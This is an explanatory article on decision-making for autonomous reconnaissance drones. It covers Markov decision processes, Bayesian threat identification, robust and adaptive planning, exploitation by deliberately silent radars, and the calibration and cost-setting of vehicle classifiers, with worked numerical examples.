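Beliefs don't tell the aircraft what to do. For that, planners commonly use a Markov decision process. Like Newman and DeSena's closed-loop model, it has states, actions and rewards. A state here describes the system's whole situation, such as "over the ridge, undetected, half the fuel left". The rewards are points for each action in each state, positive for useful observations and negative for fuel or exposure. Two more parts complete the model:

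- The *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
- The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as fuel already burned.

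The solution is a decision rule, a mapping from the situation to an action. To find it, the software computes a value for every state:

*V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]*

*s* is the present state, *a* an action, *R* the reward, γ the discount factor and *T* the probability of reaching the next state *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. *V* is on both sides of the equation, so the software starts with a guess for every state and recalculates until the values stop changing.

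For example, suppose that the rest of the mission is worth 40 points to an undetected aircraft and nothing to a detected one, and that γ is 0.98. A close pass over a site earns 5 points but carries a 10 per cent chance of detection, so it is worth 5 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 40, or 40.3 points. A distant pass earns 3 points and carries no risk, so it is worth 3 + 0.98 × 40, or 42.2 points. The aircraft should keep its distance, although the close pass earns more points immediately.

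Choi and Li used a discount factor of 0.98 in their first simulation. Under the interpretation in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the aircraft plans as if the mission had a 2 per cent chance of ending after each step, and so would last about 50 steps on average.

Somebody has to set the rewards, including how many good photographs are worth one lost aircraft, because mathematics can't determine them. A commander who disagrees with those values will disagree with the resulting plan, however well the software computes it.

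### When part of the state is hidden

The aircraft over the hills can observe its own fuel and position, but not which kind of radar it is facing. A model with hidden states like this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. It adds a set of possible observations and the chance of each one in each state. *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (2025), a survey, lists more than a dozen works that apply such models to drones that explore or gather information.

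The decision rule can no longer use the true state, so it uses the beliefs instead. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that correctly computed beliefs summarise everything useful in the record of past actions and observations, so the software can discard the record. Keeping only the most probable state would not be enough. Passive is the most probable kind both after one silent look, at 0.56, and after eight, at 0.96, but greater caution may be justified after only one.

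If the hidden state can change, the update takes two steps. The software first works out where the action may have led, then applies Bayes' rule to the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. Each attempt to move east has a 90% chance of succeeding and otherwise sends the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. After two attempts in which the robot does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost square has risen from 0.33 to 0.74. Most of the information comes from the absence of a signal, as with the silent radar.

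A system designed as if it could see the true state does not act more cautiously when it is unsure. *Perception-Limited UAV Positioning* (2026) discusses drones that position themselves according to whether an obstacle blocks their line of sight. A decision rule trained with perfect information about the obstacles does not represent its own uncertainty. If designers also calculate the training rewards from an estimate of the line of sight, errors in the estimate distort the rewards.

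Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because a full plan must specify an action after every possible series of observations. With three actions, two possible observations and only five steps, a plan must specify an action at 31 points, so there are 3³¹ different plans, more than 600 trillion. Kaelbling and colleagues describe earlier methods for discarding plans that are never the best, and add one of their own that builds up the useful plans without first generating all the others. Many newer programs use an approximation. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) describes a method that samples states from the current beliefs and simulates what might follow, rather than working through every possibility.

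### Looking harder and being seen

Looking for longer or from closer generally yields more information but raises the chance of exposure. In the example, it takes eight silent looks in a row to bring the belief in a passive site above 95 per cent. If each look carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over all eight is 34 per cent.

Flying closer would help if the receiver then picked up weak transmissions that it misses from a distance. Suppose this halves the chance that a look at an intermittent radar detects nothing, from 0.6 to 0.3, and leaves the other chances unchanged. Three close looks then achieve what took eight distant ones. But if each close look carries a 15 per cent chance of exposure, the total risk over three looks is 39 per cent, and the aircraft would have done better to stay back.

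Choi and Li build this conflict into their rewards. In their model, new exposure can occur only when the aircraft uses its sensors, and the aircraft has to alternate between sensing and moving so that it doesn't linger in one place. Their first simulation subtracts 50 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, so the aircraft loses 5 points for a look with a 10 per cent chance, but only 1 point for the effort of most kinds of look. Three of the four sensing modes each suit one kind of threat, and the fourth is a safe default. The best mode therefore depends on the kind of threat, which the aircraft can identify only by using its sensors.

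After each look, the model updates a record of whether exposure occurred, and later plans rely on that record. This gives the modeled aircraft an advantage, because a real one often cannot determine whether it was exposed. A site that only listens gives no sign that it has detected anything, so the aircraft may continue as if it were undetected.

### What one more look is worth

A look is useful to the extent that it can improve a later choice. The *value of information* is the average value of the best choice after the look minus the value of the best choice without it. This value does not include the downsides of looking, so the planner then compares the two.

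Suppose that after one silent look the aircraft must stay and photograph the site or leave. Leaving scores 0 points. Staying gains 20 points if the site is passive, but loses 10 if the radar is intermittent and 60 if it is always on.

If the aircraft doesn't take another look, the average value of staying is 0.5625 × 20 − 0.375 × 10 − 0.0625 × 60 = 3.75 points, so it should stay.

With another look, there are two cases:

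- The look is silent, with a probability of 0.74. The beliefs move further towards a passive site, and staying is now worth about 10.2 points.
- The look picks up a pulse, with a probability of 0.26. Staying would now lose about 14.3 points on average, so the aircraft leaves and gets nothing.

The average is 0.74 × 10.2, or 7.5 points before rounding. The look is therefore worth 7.5 − 3.75 = 3.75 points, all from the second case, in which the pulse prevents a bad decision. If the penalty for exposure is 50 points, as in Choi and Li's first simulation, the look is worth taking as long as it raises the chance of exposure by less than 7.5 percentage points.

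The value of another look falls to 0.3 points after two silent looks and to nothing after three. A pulse on the next look would still make an intermittent radar the most probable kind, but staying would remain the better choice, at about 3.4 points. An analyst at headquarters might want to know which radar it is, but the answer would not change the choice, so a planner that counts only the photographs would not spend fuel on another look.

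Judging one look at a time can also end a search too early. After three silent looks, a fourth alone has no value, but a fourth and fifth together are worth about 0.3 points, because two pulses in a row would be enough to make the aircraft leave. Planning over beliefs automatically accounts for such combinations, as far ahead as the computer can search. Choi and Li's planner uses a simpler method. It rewards each look for what that look collects and keeps the list of possible threats fixed while computing a plan, so it does not work out how a look might change later choices.

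### Threats missing from the list

All of this assumes that the true threat is on the list. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner has "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. Choi and Li's theory also requires the true prototype to be among the candidates, and they warn that the resulting decision rule can be biased if the software settles on the wrong one. Planning for the worst case doesn't protect against a missing threat, because the software plans only for the worst threat on its list. Choi and Li's simulations didn't test this problem, because every simulated threat was one of the listed kinds.

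Bayes' rule only moves probability between the possibilities on the software's list, and the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the vehicle under the netting is a new radar that transmits continuously on frequencies the aircraft's receiver doesn't cover. After ten looks with no signal detected, the software puts the probability of a passive site at 98 per cent, even though the radar may have been tracking the aircraft the whole time. More looks would only make the software more certain of the wrong answer. Drones in Ukraine have evaded jammers in much the same way.

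In such cases, belief concentrates on the entry closest to the truth as observations accumulate. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives this result for a finite list, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a more general version. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much worse a model predicts the data than the true one would.

The nearest entry can still be a poor match. An unlisted radar might be silent in 75 per cent of looks. After 100 looks, 75 of them silent, the software's belief in an intermittent radar is almost 99 per cent. But an intermittent radar should produce about 60 silent looks, and 75 is three standard deviations too many. The belief is this high only because the passive site fits even worse. If two wrong entries are equally close to the truth, belief doesn't reliably settle at half each. *Inconsistency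 of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how random variation in the data can lead the software to assign a high belief to one of them.

Classifying an unlisted threat as the listed kind it most resembles can be helpful. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) tested a system that identifies drones by their radar echoes. When an unlisted drone resembled a listed one, the system assigned it to the right family every time, even with a fairly noisy signal. A modified version of a familiar radar may not need a new entry either. The danger comes from threats that have signals like those of a listed kind but differ in what they can do to the aircraft.

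A classifier that has only known classes to choose from may give an unfamiliar transmitter a familiar label with high confidence, as *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021) notes. An obvious remedy is to add an "unknown" class, as *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) does for drone radio signals.

To update the extra entry, however, Bayes' rule requires the chance that an unknown threat stays silent, which nobody knows. Suppose the planners give the entry a starting probability of 1 per cent. If they guess that an unknown threat is silent half the time, ten silent looks reduce the entry to less than 0.01 per cent. If they guess that it is silent 95 per cent of the time, the same ten looks raise the entry to about 5 per cent.

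Software can also check whether the observations would be surprising under every kind on its list and, if so, alert an operator or turn back. That check would catch the radar with 75 silent looks out of 100. It would miss the one on frequencies the receiver doesn't cover, because ten silent looks are what a passive site should produce. To find that radar, the aircraft would need a different kind of sensor, or somebody would have to think to add it to the list.

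## How a plan adapts as evidence about the threat comes in

A better estimate of a threat is useful only if the aircraft acts on it. Engineers and soldiers both call this adaptation, but they use the word for at least three different things.

*Replanning during a mission* means computing a new plan when the system's beliefs change, without changing the software or its list of possible threats. For example, an aircraft might turn towards the next valley after detecting a pulse. *Learning during a mission* would change the software's models or its decision rule in flight, for example if the aircraft worked out by itself how an unfamiliar radar behaves. *Modification between engagements* is work that people do on the ground, such as retraining an image-recognition model, fitting a different radio or adding an entry to the list of threats.

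In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean modifying systems between engagements. They consider adaptation during a fight unrealistic with current technology, and want the Australian Army to be able to produce, check and install updates within 24 to 72 hours. In one of their examples, jamming cut a robotic vehicle unit's main radio links during a NATO exercise, and technicians fitted radios on other frequencies and an optical link overnight. Their scepticism is reasonable for learning during a fight, but it can't apply to replanning, since the OPISR vehicles were already choosing their own movements in 2011.

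West and colleagues also distinguish adaptability from flexibility, which they define as choosing from a fixed set of options. By that definition, a planner that works from a fixed list of threat prototypes is flexible but not adaptable, and people on the ground have to add any prototypes it lacks. Air forces already do this for electronic-warfare aircraft by updating their libraries of radar signatures in or near the theatre of war, but in flight each aircraft has only the library it took off with.

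### Planning for the likeliest threat or the worst one

The *credible set* contains the threat prototypes that the software still treats as possible at a given place. *Nominal planning* assumes the most probable prototype is true and ignores the others. *Robust planning* finds the worst result each action could have under any prototype in the set, then chooses the action whose worst result is best.

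The two methods can disagree about what to do with the vehicle under the netting. After one silent look, the vehicle is most likely a passive site, so a nominal planner stays to photograph it and predicts the full 20 points. A robust planner leaves and scores 0, because the vehicle might still be an always-on radar, and staying would then lose 60 points. A planner that averaged over the beliefs would stay, like the nominal planner, but its expected score would be only 3.75 points.

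For a whole mission, robust planning changes one thing in the value equation of an ordinary decision process:

*V(s) = max over a of { min over θ in U of [ R(s, a, θ) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′, θ) × V(s′) ] }*

Here θ is a prototype and *U* is the credible set at the aircraft's location. The reward *R* and the transition probabilities *T* now depend on the prototype. For each action, the software uses the prototype that gives the lowest value. In the nominal version, the software sets θ to the most probable prototype instead of taking a minimum.

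*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains the robust equation as a turn-based game between the planner and an imaginary adversary. The planner picks an action, then the adversary picks the most harmful model from the permitted set, and the next state is drawn at random according to that model.

The adversary makes a separate choice for every state and action, which can make the plan too pessimistic. Even if intelligence staff know that the enemy has only one mobile radar, the plan will guard against a radar in every valley. Choi and Li accept this pessimism because treating the choices as separate lets a computer solve the problem quickly.

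### A planner that becomes less cautious

Choi and Li published the first version of their adaptive planner in December 2025. It starts with robust planning and moves towards nominal planning as evidence accumulates. They developed it from the method in *Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024), which also plans for the worst case while identifying the true prototype. Sun, Qi and Shen assumed that the system never returned to a state it had left. Choi and Li removed that assumption because surveillance aircraft constantly revisit places.

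Their model represents the search area as a map of locations joined by permitted flights. Each location has one hidden threat prototype, which stays the same for the whole mission. At the start every prototype is equally probable, and every credible set contains the full list. The software then repeats this cycle:

1. It solves the robust equation with the present credible sets to obtain a decision rule.
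2. The aircraft uses the sensing mode that the rule prescribes for its location and receives a reading.
3. The software updates its beliefs about that location by Bayes' rule.
4. If the probability of one prototype has reached a high threshold, the software locks onto it and discards all the others. Otherwise, it removes only the prototypes whose probability has fallen below a low threshold.
5. The aircraft flies to a neighbouring location and senses again. After a set number of steps, the software computes a new plan.

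The aircraft earns points for information and for novelty. Novelty points build up while a location goes unvisited, so that the aircraft doesn't spend the mission at one rewarding spot. Each time it is exposed, it loses points immediately and then incurs a penalty that fades over the following steps. Another penalty grows logarithmically with the total number of exposures, so the tenth exposure adds less to it than the second.

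As the credible sets shrink, the worst remaining case usually becomes less bad. In the netting example, suppose the software removes prototypes below 1 per cent and locks onto any that passes 95 per cent. After two silent looks, the always-on radar drops out, and the worst loss from staying falls from 60 points to 10. The robust planner would still leave, and would stay only after the eighth silent look, when the passive site passes 95 per cent and becomes the only entry.

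Choi and Li also calculate how much value the planner can give up on paper by being cautious. At any moment, the robust value is at most

*(Δr + γ × M × Δp) ÷ (1 − γ)*

below the nominal value. Δr is the largest difference in reward between the most probable prototype and any other in the set, Δp is the corresponding difference in transition probabilities, and *M* is an upper limit on the size of the values. If the prototypes differ by at most 2 points per step and don't affect movement, a discount factor of 0.98 gives a maximum difference of 100 points. When every set has shrunk to the true prototype, the difference is zero and the plan is the best one for the actual threats.

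### Results in simulation

Choi and Li compared their planner with a nominal planner, which also updated its beliefs, and a static robust planner, which kept the full list throughout. The first experiment had 12 locations, 3 prototypes and 100 runs of 2,000 steps. The second used the same map for 100 runs of 3,000 steps. Its readings were messier and could cluster around several values or occasionally be very large. The table gives means for both experiments and standard deviations for the second.

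| Planner | Exposures, first | Total reward, first | Exposures, second | Total reward, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust | 39 | 9,861 | 77 ± 26 | 4,417 ± 3,101 |
| Nominal | 241 | −7,782 | 109 ± 40 | −154 ± 5,352 |
| Static robust | 90 | 191 | 88 ± 12 | −1,998 ± 1,506 |

Nominal planning gathered the most information in both experiments, but penalties for exposure outweighed this advantage. It never used the safe default sensing mode, while the static planner used only that mode. The adaptive planner began with the safe mode and switched to more rewarding ones as it identified the threats.

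In these experiments, adapting was sometimes worse than following rules fixed before launch. The nominal planner adapted throughout the first experiment and still did far worse than the static planner, which did not adapt. Adaptation helped when the software stayed cautious until it had evidence. In the second experiment, nominal planning had a higher mean reward than static planning, so which of these two simpler methods did better depended on the settings.

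Most of the nominal planner's exposures happened early. When a later experiment ran the same 12-location map for 8,000 steps, the planner's mean rose only to 442, so about 240 exposures came in the first 2,000 steps and about 200 in the next 6,000. The static planner reached 365, about the same rate as before. The adaptive planner reached 103. After the early period, it had roughly one exposure per 100 steps, against 4.5 for the static planner. Knowing the threat evidently made the simulated aircraft safer than permanent caution did, because the aircraft could choose a mode that suited the threat.

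The second experiment better shows what a commander could expect from one mission. With 100 runs per planner, the differences between the means are unlikely to be due to chance, but individual runs varied widely. If the results followed bell curves, a nominal run would outscore an adaptive run about 23 per cent of the time, and an adaptive run would have more exposures than a static run about 36 per cent of the time.

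The ranking also depends on the penalty for each exposure. In the second experiment, the nominal planner collected about 8,415 points' worth of information and the adaptive planner about 7,335. With only the immediate penalty of 10 points per exposure, the nominal planner would have won by about 7,324 points to 6,562. The adaptive planner won because each exposure also had a lingering penalty, which could add 50 points or more over a long mission. Considering information and exposures alone, the two planners would tie at a penalty of about 34 points per exposure. Someone who valued the photographs more, or the aircraft less, could reasonably prefer the nominal planner.

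Exposure never ended a simulated mission. In the first experiment, the adaptive aircraft was exposed an average of 39 times and kept flying, whereas a real aircraft might not survive its first exposure. Choi and Li could have made loss of the aircraft an end state with no further reward. The early steps, when the software has the least evidence about the threat, would then have mattered much more.

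Choi and Li tested how the planners scaled on maps of 9 to 40 locations, with 10 runs of 8,000 steps for each kind and size of map. The adaptive planner had the highest mean total reward on every map. Its mean exposures ranged from 103 to 152, compared with 402 to 931 for nominal planning and about 365 for static planning. On plain grids, the nominal planner's exposures almost doubled as the map grew from 12 locations to 36, because it could guess wrong about each added location.

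The time needed to narrow every reachable location down to one prototype grew roughly in proportion to the number of locations, and the slowest case took about 5,200 steps. Each step took about 32 milliseconds to compute, so computing would not delay an aircraft that has minutes to choose its next valley. But if each step also required a look and a short flight that together took one minute, 5,200 steps would last more than three and a half days. The results therefore apply best to aircraft that patrol the same region repeatedly, and much less to a single flight that might pass each valley twice.

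Neither of the planners used for comparison weighted every prototype by its probability. Nominal planning considers only the most probable prototype, and static planning gives an almost impossible prototype as much influence as a likely one. A planner that used a probability-weighted average would account for a small chance of a disastrous radar without treating it as certain. The experiments show that the adaptive method beats these two extremes, but they do not show that planning for the worst case beats averaging.

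### What the guarantee covers

Choi and Li prove that the true expected value of the plan is at least the planned worst-case value whenever every true prototype is still in its credible set. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ, and for every state *s* at once,

*true expected value(s) ≥ planned worst-case value(s)*

where δ is the probability that at least one location's true prototype is missing from its set.

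The theorem holds because the planned value is the plan's lowest value under any permitted combination of prototypes. If the true combination is permitted, the plan's value under it can't be lower. This is a sound reason to use the worst case, but the remaining difficulty is knowing how small δ is, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The guarantee covers the expected score, which is an average over many possible missions, so any single mission can turn out worse. It is stated in points and does not limit exposures. If the planned worst case is −500 points, the average is guaranteed to be no lower than −500, which might not reassure a commander. The guarantee applies to a plan computed at one moment, with the novelty scores and the record of past exposures fixed at their current values.

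If the list of prototypes is complete, static robust planning has the strongest guarantee, because it never removes the prototype that matches the actual threat. It still had more exposures than the adaptive planner in both experiments. Adaptive planning improves the average result by accepting some risk that the guarantee will fail, and each prototype the software removes may add to that risk.

### Eight silent looks

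Suppose the vehicle under the netting is an intermittent radar. After eight looks that detect no signal, the software assigns a 96 per cent probability to the site being passive. If the lock is set at 95 per cent, the software then removes the intermittent radar from the credible set. Under Choi and Li's rule the set can only shrink, so the radar never returns to it.

An intermittent radar is silent in 60 per cent of looks, so the chance that it stays silent eight times in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 per cent. The software can also lock wrongly later, after a pulse or two and then a longer silence. If the aircraft keeps looking until the software locks onto something, the total chance of locking onto the passive site is about 4 per cent. The guarantee requires the software to be right about every location, so the risk increases with the number of locations. If all 12 locations had intermittent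 radars, the chance of at least one such mistake would be nearly 40 per cent.

These figures assume that the looks are independent. If all eight are close enough together to fit within one of the radar's long silences, as they easily could be, the chance that the radar is silent for all eight is close to 60 per cent.

Later evidence doesn't correct the plan. Three pulses in a row after the lock would make an intermittent radar the more probable kind, at 71 per cent. The software would still update all three probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it would continue to plan as if the site were passive. In the photography example, it would calculate a gain of 20 points from staying when it would actually lose 10.

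A crew can also create the silence on purpose. Soldiers on a hilltop could warn the crew whenever the aircraft approached, and the crew could keep the radar off until the aircraft had left. The crew would then control the probability of eight silent looks. The radar can't track anything while it is off, but after the eighth look the aircraft would behave as though no radar were there, and the crew could choose the best moment to switch it on.

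Choi and Li write that opponents may act strategically, but their model does not treat the threat as a second decision-maker. The robust equation includes an imaginary adversary, but it can choose only among prototypes still in the set, whereas a real crew can influence which prototypes the software removes.

Robust planning with a fixed set offers some protection against a crew that changes its behaviour. Grand-Clément explains that, with sets like Choi and Li's, the adversary has a best strategy that depends only on the current state and action, so it gains nothing by varying its choice over time. The static planner's worst-case value therefore also covers a radar that switches between listed behaviours halfway through the mission. The adaptive planner loses that protection when it removes a prototype, because what the crew has done so far rules out a future behaviour only if the crew can't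 change.

A predictable aircraft gives the crew another advantage. Choi and Li's software always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so an opponent with a copy of it could work out where the aircraft would go next. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the planner has two actions and the adversary tries to guess which one it will take. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing, but choosing at random with equal chances guarantees half the reward. Random choice doesn't help in this way in Choi and Li's equation, because their imaginary adversary responds after the planner has acted.

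### Ways to undo a wrong conclusion

A higher threshold makes accidental errors rarer. With a lock at 0.99, the software would need 12 silent looks instead of 8, and an intermittent radar stays silent that long in only 0.2 per cent of cases. But if each look carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the four extra looks raise the total chance from 34 to 46 per cent. A crew that deliberately keeps its radar off can also do so for 12 looks as easily as for 8.

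Another fix is to let the credible set grow again, for example by having the software readmit any prototype whose probability rises above 10 per cent. After eight looks without a pulse, the first pulse raises the probability of an intermittent radar from 4 to 13 per cent, so the next plan would guard against it again. This would be easy to program, since the software already has the probabilities.

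Readmission would weaken the theory, because Choi and Li's proof that the planner eventually settles on the best plan relies on sets that stop growing. A set that keeps expanding and shrinking could make the aircraft alternate between bold and cautious plans. The worst-case guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the truth be in the set when the software makes the plan. But readmission works only after the radar transmits, and a radar crew that waits until the aircraft is close might need just one transmission.

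The software could instead assume from the start that a site may change. Before each look, it would move a little probability from each prototype to the others. If the radar example excludes the always-on kind, and there is a 5 per cent chance between looks that a passive site becomes an intermittent radar or the reverse, the belief in a passive site levels off at about 91 per cent. However long the silence continues, the belief stays below the 0.95 needed for a lock.

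A robust planner that can't exclude the intermittent radar also never lets the aircraft stay and photograph the site, even if the site really is passive and the aircraft has found it silent a hundred times. Somebody has to decide how often crews change their behaviour, and observing a single passive site isn't enough to estimate that rate. Ground staff could estimate it from records of earlier flights and install it before the next one. This modification between engagements could improve the replanning that follows.

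The planner could avoid the all-or-nothing step by averaging over its beliefs. If the probability of the intermittent radar is 9 per cent, staying is worth 0.91 × 20 − 0.09 × 10, or about 17 points, so the aircraft would stay. If the penalty for being wrong were 300 points, it would leave. The planner wouldn't need a lock, but it would lose the worst-case guarantee and depend heavily on the accuracy of its probabilities. A crew that stays silent on purpose makes those probabilities inaccurate too.

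### Learning from simulated opponents

Reinforcement learning produces a decision rule by trial and error. The software tries actions in a simulator many times and adjusts the rule, often a neural network, to favour actions that earned more reward. Developers don't have to specify the chance of every reading for every threat, but they do have to build the simulator and decide how its opponents behave. Choi and Li consider the method impractical for safety-critical missions, because it usually requires extensive exploration and lacks safety guarantees.

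A network can respond to patterns that a short list of prototypes leaves out. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes drones on stealth reconnaissance missions. The software predicts what the enemy intends to do from its past movements and adds this prediction to the drone's description of the situation, so the drone can start to manoeuvre before it enters radar range. In Choi and Li's model, each threat stays at one location and keeps one kind of behaviour, so there are no movements to predict.

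Other researchers also model the opponent's choices. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines learning with hypergames, which are games whose players may understand the game differently. A hypergame would describe the silent radar well, since the crew knows that the silence is deliberate while the aircraft's software treats it as chance. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) gives the drone an adversary with its own decision rule. That work concerns safe flight around obstacles rather than surveillance, but a designer could similarly train a reconnaissance drone against a simulated crew rewarded for fooling it.

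Learning of this kind normally takes place before take-off. In the air, the network applies a fixed decision rule, though the drone's behaviour can change with every reading. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) lets the drone switch among several learned rules. This resembles the choice among prototypes and has a similar weakness, because the drone can switch only to a rule trained in advance.

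The simulated opponents replace the list of threats. If none of them ever stays silent on purpose, training gives the network no examples from which to learn caution about silence. Recorded data might not fill this gap, since West and colleagues warn that military data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

Choi and Li's planner is also easier for an engineer to inspect than a neural network. It keeps a credible set for each location, so an engineer could see in a log that it removed the intermittent radar after the eighth look. A neural network keeps no such record, and finding out why it flew closer could take a long investigation. Choi and Li compared their planner only with nominal and static robust planning, so they didn't test whether a learned rule would do better. A useful comparison would test both against a radar crew that can see the aircraft coming and decide when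 to transmit.

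## Why identifications fail and what an error costs

In the netting example, the software received one of two readings, a pulse or silence, and already had the probability of each for every kind of threat. A camera produces an image, which a neural network trained on labelled pictures has to turn into probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance that a vehicle is military. If those probabilities are wrong, even a faultless planner will choose badly.

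### Follow or keep scanning

How much a bad choice matters depends on what each mistake costs. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, work through the case of a drone whose mission is to find and follow adversary military vehicles. One vehicle at a time drives through its view. The drone can follow the vehicle or keep scanning the area, and software on board makes the choice. They assign these illustrative costs:

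| Vehicle | Follow | Keep scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly military | 50 | 0 |
| Civilian | 75 | 0 |
| Adversary military | 0 | 100 |

A network estimates the probabilities that the vehicle is friendly (*f*), civilian (*c*) or adversary (*a*). On average, following then costs 50*f* + 75*c* and scanning costs 100*a*. The drone takes the cheaper option, so it follows when

*50f + 75c < 100a*

If no friendly vehicles are present, *a* is 1 − *c*, and the drone follows when 75*c* is less than 100 × (1 − *c*), which is true whenever *c* is below 100/175, or about 57 per cent. The drone therefore follows some vehicles that its own network rates as more likely civilian than military. When *c* is 55 per cent, for example, the average penalty is about 41 points for following and 45 for scanning.

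The limit falls as the cost of following a civilian rises. If that cost is *K* points, the limit is 100 ÷ (100 + *K*), which gives 25 per cent for a cost of 300 and 10 per cent for a cost of 900. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so multiplying every number in the table by ten would not change any decision.

### Who sets the costs

When the penalty for following a civilian rises from 75 to 300, the drone no longer follows vehicles that it rates as 25 to 57 per cent likely to be civilian. The camera and the network are the same. Whoever raised the penalty decided that the drone should follow fewer civilians, even if more adversaries get away.

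Mathematics cannot supply these numbers, just as it cannot supply a planner's rewards. Deciding how many missed launchers would justify following one family's car is a moral judgement, and also a legal one if the pursuit could end in an attack. Canal and colleagues call a missed adversary a mission failure and a followed civilian "problematic", but they weight the first only a third more heavily than the second, a ratio that a commander might reasonably reject.

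A companion example about disaster relief recommends that a domain expert design the costs. For a surveillance drone, no single expert has all the relevant knowledge. An intelligence officer can estimate what a missed launcher might do, a lawyer knows what the force may not do, and the commander answers for the result. It would make sense for the commander to approve the cost table before take-off, and for the table to state what the drone will do as a result of the scores. "This drone will follow vehicles that are up to 57 per cent likely to be civilian" is much easier to object to than "civilian: 75".

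The table is also crude. It assigns one penalty for following a vehicle, whether for two minutes or two hours. Missing a fuel lorry carries the same penalty as missing a missile launcher. The table also leaves out who receives the drone's reports, although a recording that nobody watches is less dangerous to a civilian than a position sent to an artillery battery.

Canal and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may be unknown in practice. They mention that the software could learn them from the costs its decisions incur, but here it would follow civilians by mistake until it had learned how bad that was. They also mention inferring the costs from people's preferences between outcomes. People could do this safely before a flight, although someone would still have to choose whose preferences count.

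### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. A classifier has *calibrated confidence* when its probabilities match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, gives the example of detections with a score of 0.8, which should be correct about 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose the network rates a vehicle 40 per cent likely to be civilian and 60 per cent likely to be an adversary. The expected penalty appears to be 0.4 × 75 = 30 points for following the vehicle and 0.6 × 100 = 60 for scanning it, so the drone follows. But if 70 per cent of the vehicles with this rating are civilian, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 points for following and only 0.3 × 100 = 30 for scanning, so scanning would have been better. Over 100 such vehicles, the mistake adds 2,250 penalty points, and the drone follows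 70 civilians when its commander had reason to expect 40.

Many errors in the probabilities don't change the decision. If the stated chance of a civilian is 10 per cent and the true chance is 40, the drone follows in either case, which is the right choice under these costs. Canal and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the probabilities for the decision they will be used to make. For the drone they choose a method called decision calibration, which adjusts the network's output until the average cost the software predicts matches the actual average cost of its choices. This requires images with known answers, which they think test flights could supply. The correction is only as good as the test flights' resemblance to the war.

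A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out. If one vehicle in ten is an adversary, a program that gives every vehicle a 10 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but does not help tell them apart. A drone needs a classifier that separates adversaries from other vehicles and gives each vehicle a well-calibrated probability.

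### Few targets among many vehicles

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. For example, an area might contain 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 belong to the adversary. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the adversary's vehicles and 5 per cent of the others would raise 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

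With the original point values and no friendly vehicles, the drone should ignore such an alert. Following would lose about 63 points on average and scanning about 15. To make half of the alerts correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were adversaries, two out of three alerts from the same detector would be correct.

Calibration that was sound in the laboratory can also fail when targets are rare in the field. Developers often train and test with similar numbers of each kind of object. If half of the test vehicles belong to the adversary, 95 per cent of this detector's alerts are correct, so a stated confidence of 95 per cent is accurate. In the area with 10 adversaries, only 15 per cent of its alerts are correct, because adversaries make up a much smaller share of the vehicles, even though each vehicle looks the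 same as it did in training.

Searching a wider area produces more false detections. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the American targeting system Maven, reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, however few real targets the area contained.

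### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift can change the detection and false-alarm rates, so a detector that did well in one place may do much worse in another.

One of the best-known military cases, made public in December 2021, involved an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. It did well in ideal conditions, then failed after what Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) called "a subtle tweak". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. In the follow-or-scan example, a drone with those figures would calculate an expected loss of 7.5 points for following a vehicle. The actual expected loss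 would be 56 points, compared with 25 for leaving it alone.

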